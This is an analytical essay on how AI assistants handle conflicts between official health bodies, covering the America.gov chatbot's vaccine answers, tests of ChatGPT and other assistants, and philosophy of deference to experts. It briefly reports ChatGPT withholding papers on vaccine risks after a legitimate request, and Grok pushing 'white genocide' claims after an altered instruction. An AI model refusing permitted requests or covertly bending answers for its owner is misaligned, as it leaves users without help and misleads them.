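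On vaccines and autism, the chatbot found that "CDC pages currently do not all say the same thing", because some older pages still reported no link. It quoted both versions and pointed to health officials in New York and Colorado who consider the new wording inconsistent with the research. It then said it could not verify a single federal conclusion covering every vaccine. This answer accurately described the government's websites but gave little help to a parent who wanted to know whether vaccines cause autism.

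Gounder asked the chatbot how it chooses between conflicting pages, and it said it prefers the agency that runs the programme, then the most recent official source. She phrased the question about hepatitis B shots for newborns in three ways, and each time the chatbot preferred the December 2025 fact sheets and never mentioned the court order. It also presented the suspended January schedule as current.

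A preference for new pages only partly explains the failure. By September the CDC, which runs the vaccine schedule, had restored the birth dose. But the restored schedule is dated July 2025, so a system that compares the dates printed on pages would rank the December fact sheet as newer. A May 2026 copy of that fact sheet still had no notice that a court had suspended the policy. Either part of the chatbot's rule could have produced the right answer if the chatbot had checked the schedule itself and when the CDC reinstated it.

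The chatbot also may not follow the rule it described. Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated preferences among sources often differ from their behaviour, and the chatbot's answer to another of Gounder's questions, about insulin, suggests a similar gap. It described a voluntary scheme from 2021 that capped the price at $35 a month in participating Medicare plans. A 2022 law had extended the cap to every Medicare drug plan, so the chatbot gave outdated information when newer official information existed.

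The White House replied that America.gov "will continue to be updated". Updates can fix these two answers fairly easily, but a design that uses only official pages is harder to fix, because the chatbot has few other sources to check officials against when their claims are disputed.

### General assistants on vaccines

The largest test of general assistants on vaccines predates the CDC's changes. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put ten questions on each of five health topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, according to HealthDay (2026). The assistants did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. The standardised score was −2.57 for vaccines and +4.35 for nutrition. A negative score means fewer problems than expected if the topic made no difference.

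One explanation is that health agencies had spent decades publishing clear, consistent answers about vaccines, while nutrition advice is full of contradictions. If so, the assistants' good performance may have depended partly on the official agreement that ended nine months later. The test can't show this, since it did not vary what the assistants read.

After the changes, in October 2026, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania ran a smaller test, asking ChatGPT whether the measles vaccine causes autism and whether healthy food protects against measles, among other questions. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination and said the best available evidence shows that the vaccine doesn't cause autism. ChatGPT cited the CDC for the recommended two doses. When asked for help refusing the vaccine,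 it suggested bringing the child's medical history to the doctor. When asked for papers on the vaccine's risks, it said it would separate real side effects from retracted claims but listed no papers, which is a poor answer to a legitimate request.

ChatGPT evidently did not adopt the CDC's new position on autism in full, even though in experiments models tend to favour government sources. But the measles vaccine is an easy case, because the CDC acknowledges on its page that there is strong evidence this vaccine is not associated with autism. Questions about the vaccines given in the first six months, or about the hepatitis B birth dose, would show more clearly what an assistant does when the CDC's latest page and the medical societies disagree.

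The two tests can't show whether assistants have become better or worse on vaccines since the CDC changed its pages, because they used different questions and standards, and the Pennsylvania test was informal. Even if ChatGPT had answered eight randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as about 31% (1 − 0.05^(1/8)) at the 95% confidence level.

### Which rule would have worked

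An assistant could follow several simple rules when official bodies conflict. The table applies five of them to the cases above.

| Rule | Aspartame, 2023 | Youth gender medicine | Airborne COVID-19, spring 2020 | Vaccines and autism | Hepatitis B birth dose, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest page | No answer: released together | Changes with each statement | Wrong | Misleading | Wrong if judged by printed date |
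| Responsible agency | Right, once the question is clear | Depends on the country | Wrong | Misleading | Right, from the current schedule |
| Majority of bodies | Right | Depends on which bodies count | Wrong | Right | Right on medical advice, silent on legal status |
| Underlying evidence review | Right | Right on evidence, silent on policy | Little available | Right, if read vaccine by vaccine | Silent on what is in force |
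| Report the split | Exaggerates the conflict | Right | Helpful if it includes aerosol scientists | False balance | Right if it includes the court order |

Preferring the newest page makes sense when an agency updates its advice as evidence comes in, as the WHO eventually did on airborne spread. It fails when an agency revises a page for some other reason, and the date doesn't show why the page changed. The July 2026 revision of the autism page, for example, came out of a negotiation over a nominee.

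The responsible agency is the right source for what a government currently recommends, unless a court has overruled it. The agency's authority over policy does not extend to facts. The CDC can change its recommendation on hepatitis B by following the lawful procedure, but it cannot change whether vaccines cause autism. The rule that America.gov's chatbot described does not distinguish between questions of policy and questions of fact.

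Siding with the majority of official bodies protects against a single captured or mistaken agency, and on autism it gives the answer that the research supports. But official bodies often follow one another. Early in the pandemic, many national agencies repeated the WHO's position on droplets, so their agreement added little evidence. On gender medicine, someone has to decide whether the American Academy of Pediatrics counts as much as the Swedish health board, and that decision may change which side has the majority.

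Consulting the underlying evidence review works best for disputed facts, because the reviewers show which studies they used and how sure they are. It would have stopped an assistant from extending the uncertainty about one vaccine to the MMR vaccine. But a review's quality depends on how the reviewers decide what counts as evidence, and a model that reads only the conclusion will miss that decision. In 2021, a WHO-funded review by Carl Heneghan and colleagues found no firm basis for concluding that the COVID-19 virus was airborne, largely because researchers had not managed to grow it from air samples. Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues replied in *The Lancet* that nobody had grown measles from room air either, and measles is undoubtedly airborne.

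Reporting only that the bodies disagree is the safest way for an assistant to avoid complaints, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. It is honest about gender medicine, where the bodies disagree over how to act on weak evidence. But on whether vaccines cause autism, it lets one political appointee make a well-studied question look open by editing a web page. An assistant can avoid this by also reporting that the CDC changed its wording under new leadership, that the medical societies reject the change, and that the large studies have found no link.

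These results suggest that an assistant should choose its rule by the type of question. If the question is what a body recommends today, the assistant should check the responsible agency and any court ruling. If the question is whether something is true, it should start from the evidence reviews and ask whether critics have found a serious flaw in them. If the remaining dispute is about values, it should describe the positions without taking a side. Sorting questions this way takes judgement, and a model could get it wrong.

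Five cases can disprove the claim that a rule always works, but they can't show how often it works. They are well known because something went wrong or somebody objected, and on most subjects the newest page from the responsible agency is probably fine. Gounder got the wrong answer under three different wordings, so a fluke of phrasing is unlikely. But her test doesn't give a reliable error rate either, because she chose the questions herself and it was one session with a new product.

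To compare the rules properly, researchers would need a list of official conflicts compiled without knowing which rule would win. They could then give a model the same pages each time and change only the dates, the agency names or the presence of a court order. They would also need an answer key, which is easy to write for the hepatitis B schedule on a given day but harder for autism if the graders include people who trust the CDC's new page. For gender medicine, graders could only check whether the model described the evidence and the positions correctly.

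## When deferring to an institution is justified

An assistant that has to choose between official bodies faces a problem that goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether someone who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001) considers a harder version in *Experts*, where two apparent experts contradict each other and a layperson must decide which to believe.

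### Choosing between rival experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could use: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a layperson, who usually can't tell whether the technical premises are true. But the layperson may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as modest evidence of expertise, and warns that a well-coached speaker can fake it. An assistant is in a better position because it can read both experts' papers in full and follow much of the technical detail. However, it sees only what a search returns, so an objection may look unanswered because the reply is behind a paywall.

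Credentials are easy to look up, but they mostly show that established members of a field consider someone competent in its methods. An assistant can also mistake an organization's name, such as that of Russia's Global Fact-Checking Network, for a credential.

As an example of interests and biases among experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An assistant can read funding statements and court filings much faster than a person. A bias shared by a whole profession is harder to detect, because the other members the assistant consults will have it too. Conservatives accuse fact-checkers of having such a shared bias.

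Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Assistants can search old forecasts and corrections, which a juror listening to two expert witnesses can't do. But people will never be able to see for themselves whether aspartame slightly raises the risk of cancer. Assistants may also fail to use what they know about past accuracy, as Ashkinaze and colleagues found when they tested models on news sites.

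*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether laypeople can reliably reach a better-justified judgement in this way. Its argument starts from experts' large advantage over laypeople, which is why Goldman has laypeople assess the experts instead of the issue. Experts have a smaller advantage over an assistant that can follow the evidence. Goldman ends by asking what kinds of intermediary could make people's trust in experts less blind, and an assistant could be one.

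### Letting a verdict replace one's own reasons

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that once a layperson has found a trustworthy authority, the authority's belief should replace the layperson's own reasons on the question rather than be added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. It is justified when the layperson conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working the question out alone. In a second version of the condition, the resulting belief must be more likely to survive the layperson's later reflection.

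The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do, whenever you overrule it you go back to your own, higher error rate. Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing, which Lackey (2018) recounts in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

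Arnon Keren, who also defends preemption, objected that a person who disagrees with an authority can suspend judgement, which at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replied that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that the layperson should then do the same. For an assistant, this would mean reporting an institution's verdict that "the evidence is inconclusive" as faithfully as a yes or a no.

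In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski adds that your reason to believe an authority does not depend on what it believes. If the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had reason to believe that instead. An assistant that treated the CDC this way would have reversed its answer on vaccines and autism as soon as the agency rewrote its page.

Lackey objects that preemption leaves no way to notice when an authority has gone wrong. People recognize a false claim by using other things they know, and preemption sets those aside. It also gives no guidance when two authorities conflict, since choosing between them means weighing evidence. Zagzebski had considered a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and accepted that such an outrageous instruction can destroy the patient's belief that the doctor is an authority. Lackey answers that the patient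 has to weigh the instruction against what they already know about pills to see that it is outrageous.

She also denies that full deference gives the best results, because a person could do better by following the authority except when certain that it is wrong. Suppose an agency is right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an assistant, judging alone, is right on 930. If they disagree on 60 questions, the agency is right on 40 of those and the assistant on 20.

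| What the assistant does | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows its own judgement | 930 |
| Always follows the agency | 950 |
| Overrules the agency on the 15 questions where it is most confident, and is right on 12 | 959 |

The last policy does best only because the assistant's confidence is a good guide in the cases where it disagrees with the agency. If the assistant were right in only 5 of those 15 cases, the total would fall to 945, and deferring would be better.

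In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower form of preemption, in which an expert's verdict sets aside only the layperson's reasons from within the expert's field. Laypeople can still use other knowledge to spot a mistake. If a doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, a patient wouldn't need medical training to see the problem, because that is more than one pill a second. Grundmann accepts that laypeople will sometimes have to believe expert claims that strike them as absurd, because many such claims are true. For example, adding 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the Earth's equator would lift it about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round (12 / 2π), but most people guess that the gap would be close to zero.

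On this version, an assistant could distrust the CDC's autism page without knowing anything about vaccines, because the wording changed under a new secretary without a major new study. The WHO's denial of airborne spread in 2020 is a harder case. The best objections came from aerosol physics, and whether an assistant could have used them depends on whether that subject is part of the WHO's field. An institution's critics and defenders will often disagree about what its field includes.

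Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, also warns that experts can exploit deference. An abusive doctor, for example, benefits if patients set aside their own sense that something is wrong. Hexsel replies that a suitably limited form of preemption does not leave people at the mercy of such experts. Grundmann has since developed his view in a book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*. According to the Social Science Research Council, the book's account leaves experts open to rational scrutiny by laypeople. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people would still have towards those who know more than they do if they rejected preemption.

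Lackey would treat experts as advisers. Their testimony is evidence, often very strong, which the listener weighs with the other evidence, as jurors do with expert witnesses. A good adviser gives reasons and can answer questions about them.

### Counting authorities that copy one another

An assistant that weighs verdicts has to decide how much each new one adds. The calculation uses odds:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

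A body's L is the probability that it would endorse the claim if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would endorse it if the claim were false. A body that endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has an L of 4. If three such bodies independently endorse a claim that started at even odds, the odds that it is true rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1.

If the second body has seen the first one's verdict, its likelihood ratio, L, must account for that. Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower will endorse the guru's claim with probability 1 whether it is true or false, so L is 1 / 1 and the odds don't change. The same holds for a follower who copies the guru 80% of the time, regardless of whether the claim is true. The follower's agreement adds support for the claim only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru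 is right than when the guru is wrong.

| What the assistant finds, starting from even odds | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One body endorses the claim | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent bodies endorse it | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| One body endorses it and two repeat the verdict | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One body endorses it, and a checker agrees who would back 90% of its correct verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones | 6 to 1 | 86% |
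| One body endorses it, two repeat the verdict, and an equally reliable independent body rejects it | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The last row shows the most dangerous mistake. An assistant that counts three bodies against one and treats all four as independent gets odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% probability, even though the evidence is evenly balanced.

Fact-checkers, Wikipedia and language models are rarely independent of one another. Suppose a health agency issues a finding. A fact-checker rates a rumour false by quoting the agency, Wikipedia's editors cite both, and a model learns the claim from all three. If the assistant then retrieves the three pages and finds that they match what it learned in training, it may have only one independent source rather than four. The experiments in which models favoured repeated text suggest that many models would be too confident in the claim.

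But most of these institutions do more than copy. A fact-checker who calls two outside specialists may catch an agency's mistake, like the checker in the table. Wikipedia is unusual because its rule against original research stops editors from using their own analysis to reject an agency's finding, so on any one source they act much like the guru's followers. But they choose between sources, and a finding that later reviews contradict should lose its place in the article. Wikipedia's agreement therefore counts for more on a subject that many reviewers have examined than on one that only a single agency has examined.

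The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third party. It is safer for an assistant to start by assuming that two pages with the same conclusion share a source. It can then look for signs that they don't, such as different data or reasoning.

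### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, thinks that Goldman's focus on independence misses the benefits of collaboration. Scientists who argue with one another and divide up the work usually reach a better-supported conclusion than they would alone, even though each then depends on the others. Goldman and Miller can both be right if such a group counts as one body with a high L. A panel of 20 specialists who have argued a question out might deserve an L of 20 to 1, but not the trillion to one that 20 independent verdicts at 4 to 1 each would give.

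Miller argues that agreement is a sign of knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Experts can also agree by luck, because they share a bias, or because they have reasons unrelated to the evidence to agree in public. In 1956, for example, geneticists on a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences issued a united report on radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

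Miller sets three conditions, each a matter of degree, for ruling out explanations of a consensus other than the experts' knowledge. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their key terms. Different lines of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion. The group must also be socially diverse. In his imaginary example of why diversity matters, all the studies of passive smoking, using several methods, find that it does not cause lung cancer, and then it emerges that tobacco companies paid for them. The evidence still points to one conclusion, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation for the consensus.

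The old consensus on stomach ulcers shows that different pressures can push experts towards the same mistake. Miller points to a prominent scientist's 1954 paper that seemed to refute the bacterial theory, the belief that nothing could live in stomach acid, and drug companies' interest in selling patients antacids for life. Such a consensus can form without everyone joining it. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, for whatever reason, the chance that all 100 accept it is less than 1%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%.

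One objection to the diversity condition is that science produced good theories for centuries while excluding most of humanity. Miller replies that some of those theories were less secure than people thought, because nobody had proposed the alternatives. An assistant can check parts of his test, such as who funded the studies and whether trials, animal experiments and population data agree. It would have had trouble applying the test to the radiation report, because the panel kept its disagreements private.

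Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, offers a simpler test that can be applied without assessing the underlying evidence. Under this test, a claim is settled for good when the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned.

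Vickers answers objections from three reviewers of his book in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* One objection was that nobody can say how much diversity is enough. Vickers replies that his test is sufficient but not necessary, so he can use a strict standard and leave doubtful cases out. He excludes nineteenth-century physics, whose practitioners were mostly wealthy white men from a few Western countries, and which would otherwise be an obvious counterexample. But the large, international and diverse scientific communities that remain are mostly recent, so other scientists have had only a few decades to overturn what they agreed on. This makes the perfect record less impressive than "the entire history of science" suggests.

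Another reviewer asked what happens when scientists later revise a claim. Vickers answers that careful wording avoids the problem. "Smoking causes cancer" will stand whatever researchers discover about the mechanism. This is useful advice for assistants, which could state the broad claim without qualification and hedge only the details.

The reviewers also doubted that anyone could tell when agreement had passed 95%. Vickers accepts that this is difficult and wants a permanent institute to survey scientists. An early trial asking whether grass is green went badly, according to Coda Story, because colleagues started debating whether colour is an objective property. In June 2023 Vickers and his colleagues asked 20,085 scientists in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and 6,807 (34%) answered. Even a unanimous result could not prove that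 95% of those invited agreed, since the doubters may have ignored the e-mail. No such survey exists for most questions that people ask an assistant.

### Disputable claims and plain verdicts

Vickers's test applies to scientific claims with a clear meaning, but many of the claims that fact-checkers rate are less clear-cut. In their 2013 article, Uscinski and Butler object not only to rating predictions but also to giving a single rating to a statement that contains several facts and to ruling on causes that specialists dispute. They think these habits rest on a naive assumption that political facts are unambiguous, so that a politician who describes them differently must be more or less lying.

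A fact-checker who rates the claim "The governor's tax cut created 50,000 jobs" Half True combines two questions in one rating. Official statistics can show whether the state gained 50,000 jobs after the cut. Whether the cut caused the gain depends on what would have happened without it, and economists may disagree about that for good reasons.

In her reply, Amazeen cited the agreement among leading fact-checkers. She also argued that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and had given no figures for how common the bad practices were. She added that some political deception is unambiguous and that somebody should expose it.

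Uscinski answered, also in 2015, that fact-checkers could agree because they share political views. The calculation above partly supports him, since agreement between people with the same bias adds little. But while shared politics could explain why two checkers doubt the same claim about a tax cut, it is a poor explanation for why they agree that a photograph is several years old. The original criticism also goes too far if it covers every claim about causes, because "smoking causes cancer" is one that nobody needs to present as a matter of interpretation. An assistant can apply the useful part of the argument by splitting a compound claim and giving each part the certainty it deserves.

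### The assistant as an authority

Many people will believe a claim because an assistant made it, so the assistant is becoming an authority itself. Zagzebski allows that even a GPS system can be authoritative for someone who navigates worse without it, although she thinks authority between people involves a kind of trust that a device can't offer.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems qualify as authorities. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald concludes that some can, after considering the objection that an AI system has no beliefs or intentions and so has nothing to pass on in the way a human expert does. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argued in 2024 that they cannot, because expertise requires understanding, which accurate predictions alone do not provide. They allow that a person and an AI system may together form an expert if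 the person uses the system well. Reliability matters most when someone only wants to know whether to believe an answer, but understanding matters more when they ask why or when the question is unlike any the system has handled before.

In presenting her adviser model, Lackey points out that laypeople who can't judge which expert is more reliable can still judge which one explains clearly, listens and takes their concerns seriously, though she says an adviser must also be reliable. Assistants do all of this patiently, but developers train them on people's preferences between answers, which rewards these qualities whether or not the answer is true. In Yang's data, users preferred longer answers and showed no sign of preferring better sources. Clarity and patience are therefore weaker evidence of expertise in an assistant than in a doctor.

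Very many people also use the same assistant. If three friends tell you that a claim is true and each of them asked that assistant, you have heard one verdict, and the odds are 4 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. People can catch some of the mistakes that newspapers or doctors make by comparing what different ones say, but they can't do this when everybody gets the same mistake from the same system. The problem grows if fact-checkers and agencies use assistants to draft their own pages, because later models will learn from those pages and seem to confirm them.

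An assistant may also judge some evidence better than the institution it cites. Under Zagzebski's condition, the institution would then not be an authority for the assistant on that subject, though it could still be one for the user. The user needs some reason to believe that the assistant is better. The track records that Goldman recommends can provide one where answers can later be checked, as with weather forecasts or computer-verifiable proofs. A good record on such questions does not guarantee good judgment in toxicology. Institutions can also have information that an assistant lacks. FDA reviewers assessing a new drug, for instance, can examine the manufacturer's unpublished trial data.

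Finally, an assistant's owner can change its answers everywhere at once. In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. People noticed because the replies were public and bizarre. A small shift in how an assistant describes one company's products or one party's policies would be much harder to spot. Politicians can also capture a public agency, as the CDC's autism page shows, but journalists could compare the old and new versions of that page within hours.

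### Three policies for an assistant

An assistant could defer to an authority by name, for example by saying only that the FDA considers aspartame safe at normal intakes. The user then knows whose claim it is, can check it, and can discount it if they distrust the FDA. The assistant's owner has less room to insert its own opinion, although it can still influence which authorities the assistant consults.

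A policy of deferring to an institution fails whenever the institution is wrong, and it gives no guidance on a rumour that started this morning. A user who already distrusts the institution learns nothing that might change their mind. Lackey describes a related case in which a cancer specialist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but the specialist hasn't seen the test results and couldn't answer questions about them. Lackey argues that an expert should not assert something flatly on that basis. An assistant makes the same mistake if it relies only on the FDA's word and leaves out "according to the FDA". It can correct this more easily than the specialist can, by reading the agency's reasons before it answers.

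Reporting the state of opinion is more modest, since the assistant says only who believes what. It suits questions on which informed people disagree, and it gives users with opposing views the same answer. But the assistant has to know the state of opinion, and reliable surveys are rare. If it counts institutions instead, it will count some of them several times. Reporting opinion may also create false balance. And when a parent asks whether to vaccinate a baby, a list of positions leaves out the answer they need.

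Of the three policies, only judging the evidence directly can catch an error that all the authorities share. It can also deal with new claims. Anthropic's instruction that Claude may disagree with official bodies when it has good reason allows for this. The drawbacks are that most users can't check the assistant's reasoning, that its mistakes reach all of them, and that a biased owner could present its own view as careful analysis. An assistant that is better than an institution on average can also be worse on the questions where they disagree.

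The example of the 1,000 questions suggests a compromise in which the assistant defers by default, overrules an authority only when it is highly confident, and says so when it does. Ordinary accuracy tests can't show whether this would work, because the assistant and the authority agree on most of the questions in them. Researchers would have to collect the disagreements, wait for later evidence to settle as many as possible, and count how often each side was right. Developers could help by publishing every subject on which their assistant disagrees with an official finding, with the date and the reasons. Outsiders could then build the kind of track record that Goldman considers the best guide to an expert's reliability.
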